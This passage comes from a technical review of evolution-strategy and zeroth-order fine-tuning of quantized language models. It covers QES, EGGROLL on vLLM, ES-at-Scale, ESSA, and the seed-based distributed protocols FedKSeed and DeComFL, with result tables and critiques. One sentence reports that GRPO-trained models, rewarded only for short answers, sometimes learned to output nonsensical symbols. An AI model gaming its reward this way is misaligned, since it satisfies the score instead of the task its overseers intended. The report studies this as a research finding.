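QES therefore stores only the seeds and scores of the last K updates and recomputes the error from them. It assumes the error was zero K updates ago, then goes through the stored updates in order, regenerating the noise, recomputing ĝ, and repeating the addition and rounding for each. This needs no forward passes, and the stored history takes a few kilobytes. The memory saving requires γ below 1, so that errors from before the window have faded, but this same decay invalidates the proof. With γ = 0.9 and K = 50, an older error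 retains at most about 0.5% of its value.

The replay also takes computation, because with a population of 30, each update would regenerate 1,500 old perturbations plus 30 new ones, each as large as the model. A shorter window reduces the number of old perturbations proportionally. The replay is also approximate, because it uses the current codes rather than the old ones to check whether a code has reached the end of its range. Fewer than 2 in 10,000 attempted changes hit such a limit, so this should rarely matter.

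Xu and colleagues tested QES on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They used two Qwen2.5 models with 4-bit weights (INT4), 8-bit weights (INT8), or 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), and ran QES for 300 updates. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Format | No tuning | QuZO | QES, errors stored | QES, errors replayed |
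|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | INT4 | 3.50 | 5.25 | 18.05 | 16.00 |
| 1.5B | INT8 | 4.20 | 4.50 | 22.10 | 26.35 |
| 1.5B | W8A8 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 15.25 | 15.35 |
| 3B | INT4 | 2.80 | 14.25 | 33.50 | 31.85 |
| 3B | INT8 | 4.50 | 15.85 | 33.30 | 37.40 |
| 3B | W8A8 | 8.20 | 10.75 | 31.70 | 21.35 |

QES beats QuZO in every row, usually by a wide margin. The table doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim that replay tracks the stored version with "near-perfect fidelity". On the 3B model in W8A8, replay scores more than ten points lower than the stored version. In INT8 it scores about four points higher on both models, although an approximation has no reason to be better than the original. Differences in both directions suggest that results vary considerably from run to run, and Xu and colleagues give one figure per setting with no measure of spread.

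The results for different windows and decays fit the threshold calculation. On the 1.5B model in INT4, with K = 50 and γ = 0.9, the smallest effective steady update is 0.05, and accuracy was 16.00%. Shortening the window to 10 with the same decay raises that minimum to about 0.07, and accuracy fell to 13.05%. With a window of 10 and γ = 0.58, the minimum is 0.21, and accuracy fell to 4.55%, barely above that of the untuned model.

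Error feedback may not explain all of QES's advantage over QuZO. Rounding should matter much less at 8 bits than at 4, yet QuZO did almost as badly at 8. Its two-point estimate may work poorly when most rewards are zero. Running QES with random rounding in place of the saved error would have separated the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues report no such test. They also don't compare QES with an evolution strategy on the 16-bit models or with reinforcement learning through QLoRA. All the evidence comes from one task and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

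### Moving a code when the evidence is strong enough

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for integer weights. Its method, EGGROLL, is an evolution strategy with low-rank perturbations, which let a server score very large populations together. For 8-bit integer weights, each update moves a code up by one, down by one or not at all, instead of calculating how far to move it.

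The perturbations come in opposite pairs, and each pair adds its better-scoring perturbation to a running total for each weight. When a weight's total exceeds a threshold in either direction, its quantized code moves one step in that direction. If the scores were unrelated to a weight, its total over N pairs would be random, with a standard deviation proportional to √N. A real tendency adds up in proportion to N, so a population 100 times as large makes the same tendency ten times as large relative to the random variation.

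The threshold replaces the learning rate. Sarkar and colleagues set it so that a chosen fraction α of the weights changes at each update, and they reduce α over the run from 1 towards zero, reaching about 6% after 1,000 updates. Their printed formula uses Φ⁻¹((1 − α)/2), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. That term is negative for every α between 0 and 1, so every weight would pass the threshold. Replacing it with Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2) gives the behaviour they describe.

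They used the rule to train a small character-level language model from scratch without floating-point arithmetic. The model has 6 layers and about 5 million parameters. With a population of 1,048,576 it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, while a transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained in 32 bits by backpropagation, reached 3.58 (lower is better, and uniform guessing would give 8). The evolution strategy needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison also somewhat favours the evolution strategy, because the two models have different architectures and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent rather than Adam. With a population of two, as in MeZO, the integer model did much worse on the same data. The experiment shows that integer weights can learn from such coarse updates if the population is large enough, but not that training this way on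 a GPU is sensible.

The fine-tuning experiment uses a more ordinary model, the 7-billion-parameter recurrent language model RWKV-7. Sarkar and colleagues rounded its weights to 8-bit integers, after which it could solve no GSM8K problems. They then tuned the quantized model to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on worked solutions, and it solved some of the problems again. The tuning repaired damage from quantization rather than teaching the model a new task. That damage was unusually severe for 8-bit quantization.

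The run also used Adam in place of the threshold rule. Stored as 16-bit numbers, Adam's running averages take 28 GB, four times as much as the 8-bit weights. The run therefore loses most of the memory saving that makes quantized tuning attractive.

### FP4 and larger models

Current models increasingly use 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) instead of 4-bit integers. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nvidia's Blackwell chips as examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores its routed experts in FP4 and most of its other weights in 8-bit floating point, and Blackwell chips multiply FP4 numbers directly. Xu and colleagues leave FP4 to future work. Zhou and colleagues used a program to select the number format for each layer, and it mostly selected integers for the weights.

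FP4 changes the problem partly because its values are unevenly spaced. Before scaling, the nonnegative values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so moving up one code adds 0.5 near zero and 2 at the top. A saved error would therefore have to be in real units, with a rounding threshold that depends on the current code.

Second, the scales are coarse. In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, each block of 16 weights has an 8-bit floating-point scale, and neighbouring scale values differ by 6 to 12%. In the MX format, block scales are powers of two, so they can only double or halve. QZO's small updates would be rounded away in such scales, just as they are in integer codes. NVFP4 also has a real-valued scale for each matrix, but tuning only those scales would mean tuning far fewer numbers. QZO could keep a high-precision copy of the block scales and carry their rounding errors forward as QES does. For a 7-billion-parameter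 model in blocks of 16, a 32-bit copy would take about 1.75 GB.

The largest language models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters, and only QZO and QuZO reached that size. QuZO did so by tuning adapters rather than all the weights.

### Choosing among the four

When correct answers are available and the model has real-valued scales, QZO is the best starting point. It needs no new rounding rules, and a tuned model differs from the original only in its scales. For a 7B model, the scales take about 0.1 GB in 16 bits, so several tasks can share one set of codes, each with its own scales.

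QES has the best evidence so far for training on rewards, though that evidence is thin. An evolution strategy could avoid the rounding problem by perturbing the scales instead of the codes, but none of the four papers tests this. At 8 bits, QES with stored errors takes 3 bytes per weight in total and allows a decay of 1. At 4 bits, replay is the only version that uses less memory than a 16-bit model, and it's better to shorten the window than to lower the decay.

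QuZO's random rounding suits hardware that lacks both the memory to store errors and the time to replay them, preferably when the weights are 8-bit. If the hardware can handle a small adapter in higher precision, the results on Llama-2-7B favour tuning the adapter instead. EGGROLL's threshold rule makes sense only when all arithmetic uses integers and the population is in the thousands or more.

The number of codes that change at each update is worth recording under any update rule. If none change, the run has stagnated. A flat loss curve alone doesn't show this, because the loss could also stay flat if the model can't learn the task.

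## Running the whole job on an inference server

An evolution strategy that trains on rewards spends most of its time generating answers, and inference engines do this faster than any other software. The most relevant engine is vLLM, an open-source program that generates hundreds of answers at once and can serve many LoRA adapters on one copy of a model. Engines normally keep the weights fixed, so training with one requires a way to generate answers under many different perturbations and a way to update the weights without restarting the engine.

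### One update on vLLM

Sarkar and colleagues use vLLM in this way for EGGROLL, their evolution strategy with low-rank perturbations. One update runs roughly as follows:

1. Load the model with adapter support switched on. A large model can be split across several GPUs.
2. Give each member of the population a seed. From the seed, generate two short random vectors for each weight matrix, which together form a LoRA adapter.
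3. Send the questions to the engine, each labelled with the adapter it should use, and collect the answers.
4. Extract the final result from each answer and compare it with the correct one.
5. Regenerate the perturbations from their seeds, multiply each by its score and add them up.
6. Add the sum to the weights in place, one layer at a time.
7. Copy the new weights to any other copies of the model, and go back to step 2 with new seeds.

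In their RWKV-7 runs, Sarkar and colleagues normalize the scores by subtracting the population's mean score on each question and dividing by a standard deviation common to all the questions. A question that every perturbed model solves therefore has no effect.

Rounding can undo part of steps 5 and 6 even in a 16-bit model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With the learning rate of 0.0005 and the population of 30 that Qiu and colleagues use, a single perturbation typically changes a weight by about 0.000017, which rounding would erase. All 30 together change it by about 0.00009, which is enough to move a weight near 0.02 about half the time. Adding up a layer's perturbations in 32 bits and rounding once is therefore safer.

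### Why a separate matrix for every answer is slow

An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,000 trillion FLOP per second in 16 bits but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. It needs to do about 300 FLOP for every byte it reads, or its arithmetic units will be waiting for data.

Suppose a layer has m inputs and m outputs and processes a batch of B tokens. The multiplication takes 2Bm² FLOP. In 16 bits, the GPU moves 2m² bytes of weights and 4Bm bytes of inputs and outputs, so the number of FLOP per byte is

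Bm / (2B + m)

With m = 8,192, this reaches 300 when B is 324. Ordinary serving reaches that level by generating a few hundred answers at once with the same weights.

If every answer uses its own fully perturbed matrix, the GPU has to move B matrices instead of one. The ratio becomes m / (m + 2), which stays below 1 however large the batch is, so the arithmetic units run at about a three-hundredth of their full speed.

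Generating one token with a 7-billion-parameter model requires reading 14 GB of weights, which takes about 4 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer takes about 2 seconds. Scoring 2,048 perturbed models one after another, with one answer each, would take 71 minutes. If 384 answers could share each reading of the weights, the same work would take less than half a minute, ignoring the cache of past tokens. Perturbing and restoring the weights is a smaller problem, taking about 17 milliseconds per perturbed model at full memory speed, plus the time to generate the noise.

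### How rank-1 perturbations share one multiplication

EGGROLL avoids the problem by giving the noise a simple structure. Write M for a layer's weight matrix, u for its input as a row vector, E for the perturbation and σ for the noise scale. In the simplest version, E is the product abᵀ of two random vectors, a with one entry per output and b with one entry per input. Such a matrix has rank 1. The layer's output is then

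u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + σ(u·b)aᵀ

The first term is the same multiplication for every member of the population, so the engine can do it for the whole batch at once. The second term needs only a dot product and a multiplication of the vector a by the resulting number.

For example, let M have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let u = (1, 2), a = (1, −1), b = (0.5, 1) and σ = 0.1. The shared term Mu is (4, 6). The dot product u·b is 2.5, so the correction is 0.25 × (1, −1) and the output is (4.25, 5.75). Building the perturbed matrix first, with rows (2.05, 1.1) and (−0.05, 2.9), gives the same result.

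At a width of 8,192, the two vectors take 33 KB, compared with 134 MB for a full perturbation, and the correction adds about 0.03% to the arithmetic. It also adds memory traffic, because the GPU has to read a and b for every answer. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that this raises the batch needed to keep the GPU busy from 324 to 352. The increase is larger for narrower layers. At 2,560, the width of Qwen3-4B, the same formulas give an increase from 392 to 564.

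Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the throughput of pure batch inference and runs about a hundred times as fast as an evolution strategy with full perturbations. They timed a single linear model of width 8,192 on one GPU, with the noise generated in advance. A language model also has to compute attention and read its cache of past tokens, and generating the noise during the pass slows EGGROLL down. The 91% is therefore best read as a measurement of the shared multiplication rather than a prediction of throughput for a complete run on vLLM.

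Rank-1 noise is much more regular than ordinary random noise, but the averaging argument for the two-point estimate still holds, because it requires only that the noise entries have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The entries of rank-1 noise, aᵢbⱼ, meet both conditions, although they aren't independent and are more often very large than those of ordinary noise. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, for smooth enough scores and small enough σ, the average rank-1 update approaches that of a full-rank evolution strategy as the matrices grow. In 16 small reinforcement-learning environments, EGGROLL did better than an evolution strategy with full-rank noise in 7, about as well in 7 and worse in 2.

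An EGGROLL update that sums 2,048 rank-1 perturbations can have a rank of up to 2,048, and later updates add further directions. vLLM handles each perturbation as a LoRA adapter, but the adapter's rank doesn't limit the rank of the total update as it does in LoRA training.

### Turning vLLM into a training runtime

vLLM already applies many adapters in one batch, because companies use it to serve customized models to different customers. It doesn't have a step that adds their weighted sum to the base model. Sarkar and colleagues supply this with a worker extension, custom code that runs inside the engine's own GPU processes and can overwrite the weights there.

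The extension first has to find the right weights. Attention uses separate matrices for queries, keys and values, but vLLM stacks them into one matrix so that it can multiply by all three at once. It may also split that matrix across GPUs. For example, the query matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 rows, and the key and value matrices have 1,024 each. When two GPUs share the model, each holds 2,048 query rows followed by 512 key rows and 512 value rows. Sarkar and colleagues build a dictionary that maps every adapter's update to the correct slice on each GPU.

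The extension updates one layer at a time and clears its temporary memory before the next, so the extra memory doesn't grow with the number of layers. The whole run needs barely more memory than ordinary serving. One group of GPUs computes the update and sends the new weights to the other copies of the model without passing them through system memory. For models too large for the control machine's memory, the program works out the shapes of the weight matrices without loading the weights.

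The published settings allow up to 384 answers in progress at a time and split each model across 2 or 4 GPUs. Sarkar and colleagues report at least 800 tokens per second with these settings, which they say they did not tune. At 800 tokens per second, one engine would need 43 minutes to generate 2,048 answers of 1,000 tokens each, so large populations need either several engines or a much higher rate.

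### What EGGROLL achieved on language models

The main test on vLLM used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without fine-tuning, and DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 mathematics questions. The population was 2,048, the perturbations had rank 1, and answers could run to 4,096 tokens. The accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | No tuning | EGGROLL | Reinforcement learning |
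|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 75.8 | 67.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| AIME24 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 33.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| MinervaMath | 21.7 | 31.3 | 40.1 |
| Average | 28.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

Sarkar and colleagues took the reinforcement-learning figures from another paper and matched its prompts, answer length and other shared settings. The averages are equal, but the scores differ by more than 8 points on MATH500 and MinervaMath, in opposite directions. The difference on AIME24 is one question out of 30. The table gives one figure per method without a measure of spread, and it doesn't compare computation. It does show that a model can gain 13 points on average using only an inference engine, which matters more for this method than the tie.

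Qwen3-1.7B was also trained on a score that counts a question as solved if any of four answers is right. The model's four answers became more varied during training, whereas training on single answers made them converge on one result.

The largest model that Sarkar and colleagues tuned with EGGROLL was the 14-billion-parameter version of RWKV-7. Tuning it took 12 hours on 32 GPUs, or 384 GPU-hours. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model, so its memory of earlier tokens has a fixed size, which lets more perturbed models fit on each GPU. Accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on AIME24, from 7% to 33% on AIME25 and from 11% to 13% on HMMT25, another mathematics competition. They chose the best checkpoint by its AIME24 score, so the AIME24 gain is probably somewhat inflated. The AIME25 gain is stronger evidence because that test wasn't used to choose the checkpoint, though both AIME tests have only 30 questions.

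This run has no baseline. Sarkar and colleagues say that GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question, was infeasible because of the memory Adam needs. Full tuning with Adam would take about 112 GB before activations, but LoRA would have needed little more than the 28 GB of weights. They did compare EGGROLL with GRPO directly on smaller RWKV-7 models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with one GPU and the same amount of time, EGGROLL reached 35% on the number puzzle Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. The GPU held 1,024 answers at once with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO, so some of EGGROLL's advantage comes from the memory GRPO uses for training.

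### Few perturbations, many answers each

ES at Scale, the method by Qiu and colleagues, perturbs the weights in place with full-rank noise. Each perturbed model answers a large batch of questions, so the GPU can reuse the same weights across the batch. A few hundred answers per perturbation are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The method requires no adapter support and works for every layer, but changing the weights in place can leave small rounding errors that EGGROLL's adapters avoid.

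The two designs spend the same answers differently. With 9,000 answers per update, one can test 30 perturbations on 300 questions each or, at the other extreme, 9,000 perturbations on one question each. For a total of T answers, with k answers per perturbation, the variance of the update is roughly proportional to

(V + kS²) / T

where V is the variance of a single answer's score and S is the standard deviation of the perturbed models' true accuracies. A model that is right half the time has V = 0.25. If S is 2 percentage points, going from one answer per perturbation to 300 raises the top of the fraction from 0.25 to 0.37, so the estimate becomes about 50% noisier in variance. If S is 5 points, the variance is four times as large. More perturbations are never worse by this measure, but when the perturbed models perform similarly, most of the noise comes from the answers and a small population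 loses little. Qiu and colleagues suggest a different reason why 30 perturbations can be enough, namely that fine-tuning a language model may involve far fewer effective dimensions than it has weights.

Their perturbed models always choose the most probable next token. The randomness is then in the weights alone, and differences in score can't come from lucky sampling. On Countdown, they used one set of hyperparameters for every model, while they searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. The best of their five reinforcement-learning baselines for each model compares with the evolution strategy as follows (accuracy in percent):

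| Model | No tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy scores higher in every comparison, by 1 to 17 points. This is the most consistent result in its favour, but it comes from a single puzzle with a simple automatic check. Sarkar and colleagues add that Qiu and colleagues don't report their hardware or running time, so the table can't show which method uses less compute.

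Qiu and colleagues claim only that their mathematics results are competitive with those of published models that other groups had tuned carefully. They report larger gains on two puzzle tasks that have no reinforcement-learning baseline. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, with a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku with a 3-billion-parameter model.

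Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for short answers. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce nonsensical symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original. With the evolution strategy, this didn't happen in any run, even without a penalty. They also call the evolution strategy's results much more consistent, with 15.5 times less spread in the reward across four runs. That ratio compares GRPO's most variable setting with the evolution strategy's least variable one. Between each method's highest-reward settings, the ratio is a little under 5.

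Qiu and colleagues presented their code at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as an open-source library, also named ES-at-Scale. They say its features include acceleration by an inference engine and runs across several GPUs. As a next step, they list dedicated infrastructure for faster inference.

### ESSA and models in 4 bits

*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) instead reduces the number of parameters to search. The method first trains LoRA adapters on worked examples with ordinary backpropagation. It then splits each adapter matrix into fixed directions and a few numbers, called singular values, that set the strength of each direction. The evolution strategy tunes only the singular values, which number about 1,800 for rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B.

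This space is small enough to use CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which combinations of parameters are worth varying together. CMA-ES keeps a table with an entry for every pair of parameters. The table has about 3 million entries here, but it would be impossible to keep one for billions of weights. Every candidate is an ordinary LoRA adapter, so an inference engine can load it without changing the base model.

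This also makes quantization easy because, as in QLoRA, the base model's quantized weights never change. Korotyshova and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-32B at three precisions, with five runs each. Accuracy on MATH500 was 84.5% with 16-bit weights, 84.1% with 8-bit and 83.4% with 4-bit. Quantization usually lowers accuracy a little even without training, so the 1.1-point drop at 4 bits doesn't necessarily come from searching at low precision.

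The largest model in the ESSA experiments was Qwen2.5-72B. In 4 bits its weights take about 36 GB, so each 80 GB GPU could evaluate a candidate by itself. GRPO with LoRA had to split each copy of the model across four GPUs. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, ESSA scored 44.7% and GRPO 44.5%. A closer comparison would have trained GRPO's adapters with QLoRA, which also stores the base model in 4 bits.

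Korotyshova and colleagues report that on 128 GPUs, ESSA brought the 32-billion-parameter model to 83.5% on MATH500 up to 7.8 times faster than GRPO with LoRA. An average step took 236 seconds with ESSA and 361 with GRPO. The backward computation took 37 seconds, a tenth of GRPO's step. Both methods spent about 188 seconds per step generating answers, but ESSA produced 32,768 answers in that time and GRPO produced 4,096. GRPO's batch was too small to fill 128 GPUs, and they did not try a larger one, so the speedup reflects this configuration more than a difference between the two methods.

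On easier tasks, the choice of optimizer seems to matter less than the small search space. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.3% on GSM8K after the initial training. GRPO with LoRA raised this to 82.3%, CMA-ES to 86.7% and a plain evolution strategy to 89.3%. Even random search over the same singular values beat GRPO, at 84.2%. The methods differ more on the harder MATH500, where random search scored 63.6%, CMA-ES 70.6% and the plain evolution strategy 73.6%. MeZO, which uses a two-point estimate, scored only 47.2%, well behind the population methods, even in a space of a few thousand numbers.

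ESSA doesn't run the whole job on an inference server, because its first stage uses backpropagation. Without that stage, it still improves the model, but less. ESSA can also need many more answers than GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ESSA used 1.76 million answers and GRPO used 0.12 million. Using that many is practical when a short program checks the answers, but much less so when another large model has to grade them.

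### Failures and their signs

Sarkar and colleagues designed the layer-by-layer update to keep the GPU from running out of memory, and Korotyshova and colleagues found that coordination and idle time made up 14% of ESSA's step. The failures below are inferences from how the software works, and Sarkar and colleagues don't report running into them.

An inference engine can answer using data computed from old weights. The settings that Sarkar and colleagues list include prefix caching, which saves the keys and values of a prompt's opening and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. After an update, the saved keys and values no longer match the model. The same could happen if the engine identifies saved data by adapter number and a new adapter reuses an old one's number. Because each update is small, the answers would still look sensible. One sign of the problem is that a saved checkpoint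 scores differently after a restart than it did in the running engine. Clearing the cache after every weight change and never reusing an adapter number should prevent both problems.

An update can also land on the wrong weights without causing an error. In the Llama-3.1-8B example, each of the two GPUs holds 3,072 rows. A program that stacked the query, key and value updates and cut the stack in half would also give each GPU 3,072 rows, so the shapes would match. But the first GPU would receive only query rows and add a third of them to its key and value weights. The adapters would still work correctly, so the perturbed models would still differ clearly in their scores, but the model itself would fail to improve or get worse. To check for this, one can apply the same perturbation once as an adapter and once in place, and the output probabilities should agree, apart from rounding.

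Scores too noisy to rank the perturbed models are harder to notice, particularly with z-scores. These always have a standard deviation of 1, so an update based on chance is about as large as an informative one. (If all the raw scores are equal, their standard deviation is zero and the z-score calculation fails.) A better check is to split each perturbed model's questions into two halves and correlate the two sets of scores across the population. The correlation may be weak even in a healthy run. If true accuracies vary by 2 points and each half has 50 sampled answers, it would be about 0.07, which is too small to detect in one update with 30 perturbations but visible in the average over 100 updates. If that average stays near zero, the run needs more questions per perturbation or a larger σ.

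## Splitting the work across machines that exchange only seeds and scores

An evolution strategy can spread its population over many machines, because each perturbed model can be scored independently. The machines must still apply the same update. In a forward-only run, they can compute it by exchanging just their scores, because each machine can regenerate the others' perturbations from their seeds. Machines that train by backpropagation usually exchange whole gradients instead.

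### The protocol

EGGROLL's basic algorithm, as Sarkar and colleagues write it, runs as follows:

1. All machines load the same weights and agree on a random generator and a rule for choosing seeds.
2. Each machine generates its own perturbations and scores them.
3. Each machine sends its scores to all the others.
4. Each machine regenerates everyone's perturbations, multiplies them by their scores, and adds the average to its own copy of the weights.

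The earlier example with the loss w₁² + 3w₂² also works with two machines. Both start at w = (2, 1). Machine A tests the direction (1, 1) and measures a slope of 10, and machine B tests (1, −1) and measures −2. They exchange these two slopes, and both compute (10 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1)) / 2 = (4, 6). With a learning rate of 0.05, both end at (1.8, 0.7), although neither has sent any weights or gradients. If each seed is computed from the machine's number and the update's number, the machines don't need to send seeds either.

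### How much data the machines send

The 14 GB gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 19 minutes to send over a 100-megabit internet connection. A population of 2,048 produces 2,048 scores, which total 8 KB at 32 bits each, regardless of the model's size.

Sarkar and colleagues shrink the scores further for very large populations. They reduce the result of each opposite pair to +1, −1 or 0, depending on which side won, if either did. Five such results have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte. The program writes +1, 0 and −1 as the digits 0, 1 and 2 and reads five digits as a number in base 3. For example, the results +1, 0, −1, −1, +1 become

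0 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 9 + 2 × 27 + 0 × 81 = 75

A population of 1,048,576 has 524,288 pairs, so its results take about 105 KB per update, plus about 52 bytes of overhead per message. This is less than 0.001% of the size of the 14 GB gradient. The packing records which member of each pair won but not by how much, so it suits update rules that use only the winner, such as EGGROLL's threshold rule for integer weights.

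At that population, computation limits the run long before network traffic does. If each perturbed 7-billion-parameter model generates one 500-token answer at the 12 trillion FLOP per second assumed earlier for generation, one update takes 170 GPU-hours. The published run with a million perturbations used a model about a thousandth of that size.

### What each machine still has to do

Every machine, or group of machines with fast links between them, must hold the whole model. Each must also rebuild every perturbation in the population, including those that other machines scored, so adding machines shortens the scoring but not the rebuilding.

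With EGGROLL's rank-1 perturbations, rebuilding the update takes one matrix multiplication per layer and about 2 FLOP per parameter for each pair, as much as processing one token. With 1,000 GPUs, the update above would take about 10 minutes to score and a minute to rebuild, if rebuilding runs at 120 trillion FLOP per second. With 10,000 GPUs, scoring would take about a minute, but rebuilding would take as long as before, so adding more GPUs would save little time.

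Full-rank noise is much slower to rebuild, because the machine has to generate a random number for every weight. *SeedFlood* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2026) avoids this by choosing perturbations from a shared set. For each weight matrix, all machines generate the same two random matrices, U and V, with r columns each. Each perturbation is the outer product of one column of U and one column of V, so its seed only has to determine two column numbers. If three machines report 0.4 for columns (1, 2), −0.1 for (2, 1) and 0.2 for (1, 2), the program adds these values into a small table A, which then holds 0.6 at (1, 2) and −0.1 at (2, 1). It then computes UAVᵀ once, however many reports there were. For thousands of reports, this was up to about 2,000 times as fast as rebuilding each perturbation separately. The machines replace U and V periodically, because otherwise the run could only search the same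 few directions.

The machines' arithmetic also has to match. If two machines use different random generators, one applies updates in directions that nobody tested. Smaller mismatches arise when machines add floating-point numbers in different orders, as different GPUs and software versions often do. Each mismatch changes a weight by about one rounding step at most, but the protocol doesn't correct these differences, so they can accumulate over thousands of updates. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so EGGROLL's all-integer training should avoid this drift. Other runs can compare checksums of the weights and send a fresh copy when the checksums differ. A checksum needs only 32 bytes, but it detects all differences, even harmless ones, so floating-point runs on mixed hardware would need a looser test, such as comparing the losses on a fixed text.

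These requirements explain why EGGROLL's system for vLLM broadcasts full weights between GPUs instead of having each copy rebuild the update. Sending Qwen3-4B's 8 GB of weights takes about 0.16 seconds over a data-centre link of 50 GB per second. A GPU running at 120 trillion FLOP per second would take about as long to rebuild 2,048 rank-1 perturbations. Broadcasting therefore adds little time, and it keeps every copy identical. Over a 100-megabit connection, the same transfer would take 11 minutes per update, and rebuilding from scores would be far faster.

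### FedKSeed and DeComFL

Most tests of the protocol on slow connections come from federated learning, the setting Spry was designed for. The standard method, FedAvg, sends the current weights to a few devices, lets each train for several steps with backpropagation, and averages the weights they return.

*Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeComFL, which replaces these transfers with seeds and slopes. The server gives all participating devices the same seeds, so they test the same perturbations on different data, and it averages their slopes for each seed. A device may take several local steps in a round, but it must undo them before the next round. Suppose a device measures a slope of 2.4 and later receives the average, 1.8, from the server and applies it. If it had also kept its own step,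 it would have moved by 4.2 along that direction and no longer matched the shared model.

Li and colleagues tuned OPT-1.3B with eight devices, two of which took part in each round. The table lists accuracy in percent and the total traffic between the server and one device:

| Task | FedAvg | FedAvg traffic | DeComFL | DeComFL traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 | 1.27 TB | 90.8 | 0.24 MB |
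| CB | 83.9 | 1.27 TB | 75.7 | 0.36 MB |
| WiC | 65.8 | 1.27 TB | 56.1 | 0.24 MB |
| RTE | 66.1 | 2.54 TB | 60.9 | 1.80 MB |
| BoolQ | 63.8 | 5.08 TB | 62.5 | 1.80 MB |

DeComFL cuts traffic by a factor of more than a million, but scores 5 to 10 points lower than backpropagation on three of the five tasks. Exchanging seeds doesn't seem to cause the loss, since a zeroth-order method that sent full weights scored about the same as DeComFL or slightly lower. Most of the gap must therefore come from replacing backpropagation.

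*Federated Full-Parameter Tuning of Billion-Sized Language Models* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedKSeed, which limits the whole run to a fixed pool of seeds, usually 4,096. The server keeps one running sum of slopes per seed. A device downloads the sums, rebuilds the current model from them, takes 200 two-point steps with seeds from the pool, and returns the slopes. For LLaMA-3B, the traffic is 17,988 bytes per round, compared with 12.76 GB for FedAvg. The smaller figure matches 4,096 sums of 4 bytes, one 4-byte seed that generates the pool, and 200 seed-and-slope pairs of 8 bytes.

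On Natural Instructions, a collection of written tasks, Qin and colleagues gave each of 738 devices a different task and tested the model on 119 others. LLaMA-3B reached a Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, of 29.8 with FedKSeed, 27.9 with FedAvg and 28.1 with federated LoRA. Backpropagation usually scores higher, but FedAvg and federated LoRA, which use it, may have taken too many local steps here. They went through each device's data once per round, which may have fitted each copy of the model too closely to a single task before the server averaged the copies. The result is weak evidence that two-point estimates are better in general. A version of FedKSeed with unrestricted seeds scored 30.2, a difference within the variation between runs, which suggests that using a small pool of seeds does little harm.

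### Joining late and saving the run

A machine that joins late can start from the original weights and apply the log of past seeds and scores. The log also works as a checkpoint, and MeZO's takes less than 0.1 MB. It stays small only if each update has few scores. A thousand updates with 2,048 scores each take 8 MB, and a thousand packed updates from a population of 1,048,576 take 105 MB, more than a typical LoRA adapter. If the weights are integers, the machine must replay the log in order, because the rounding of each update depends on the weights' values at that step.

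Replaying the updates can take far longer than downloading the model. Qin and colleagues calculate that 30 rounds with 50 devices, each taking 200 steps per round, produce 300,000 updates. For LLaMA-3B, replaying them takes more than 60 hours on an Apple M2 laptop and more than 5 on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre GPU. The 16-bit weights are about 6.4 GB and take less than 9 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. The laptop could replay about 700 updates in that time.

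FedKSeed's seed pool limits how much a device must replay, because the device can add up all the slopes for a seed and regenerate its noise once. At the same speed, replaying 4,096 perturbations takes about 50 minutes on the laptop and 4 minutes on the V100. That is still a lot of work for a laptop that has to repeat it every time it takes part. Qin and colleagues measured that 1,000 updates used 8% of the laptop's battery, so one full rebuild would use about a third. It is usually better to download the full weights occasionally and replay a short log of the updates since then.

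The pool also limits what the model can learn, since the total change is a combination of the same 4,096 random directions. Accuracy fell when the pool was too small, and Qin and colleagues recommend 1,024 to 4,096 seeds for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Larger pools didn't help, because the number of steps stayed the same and each seed got fewer of them.

### Running without a server

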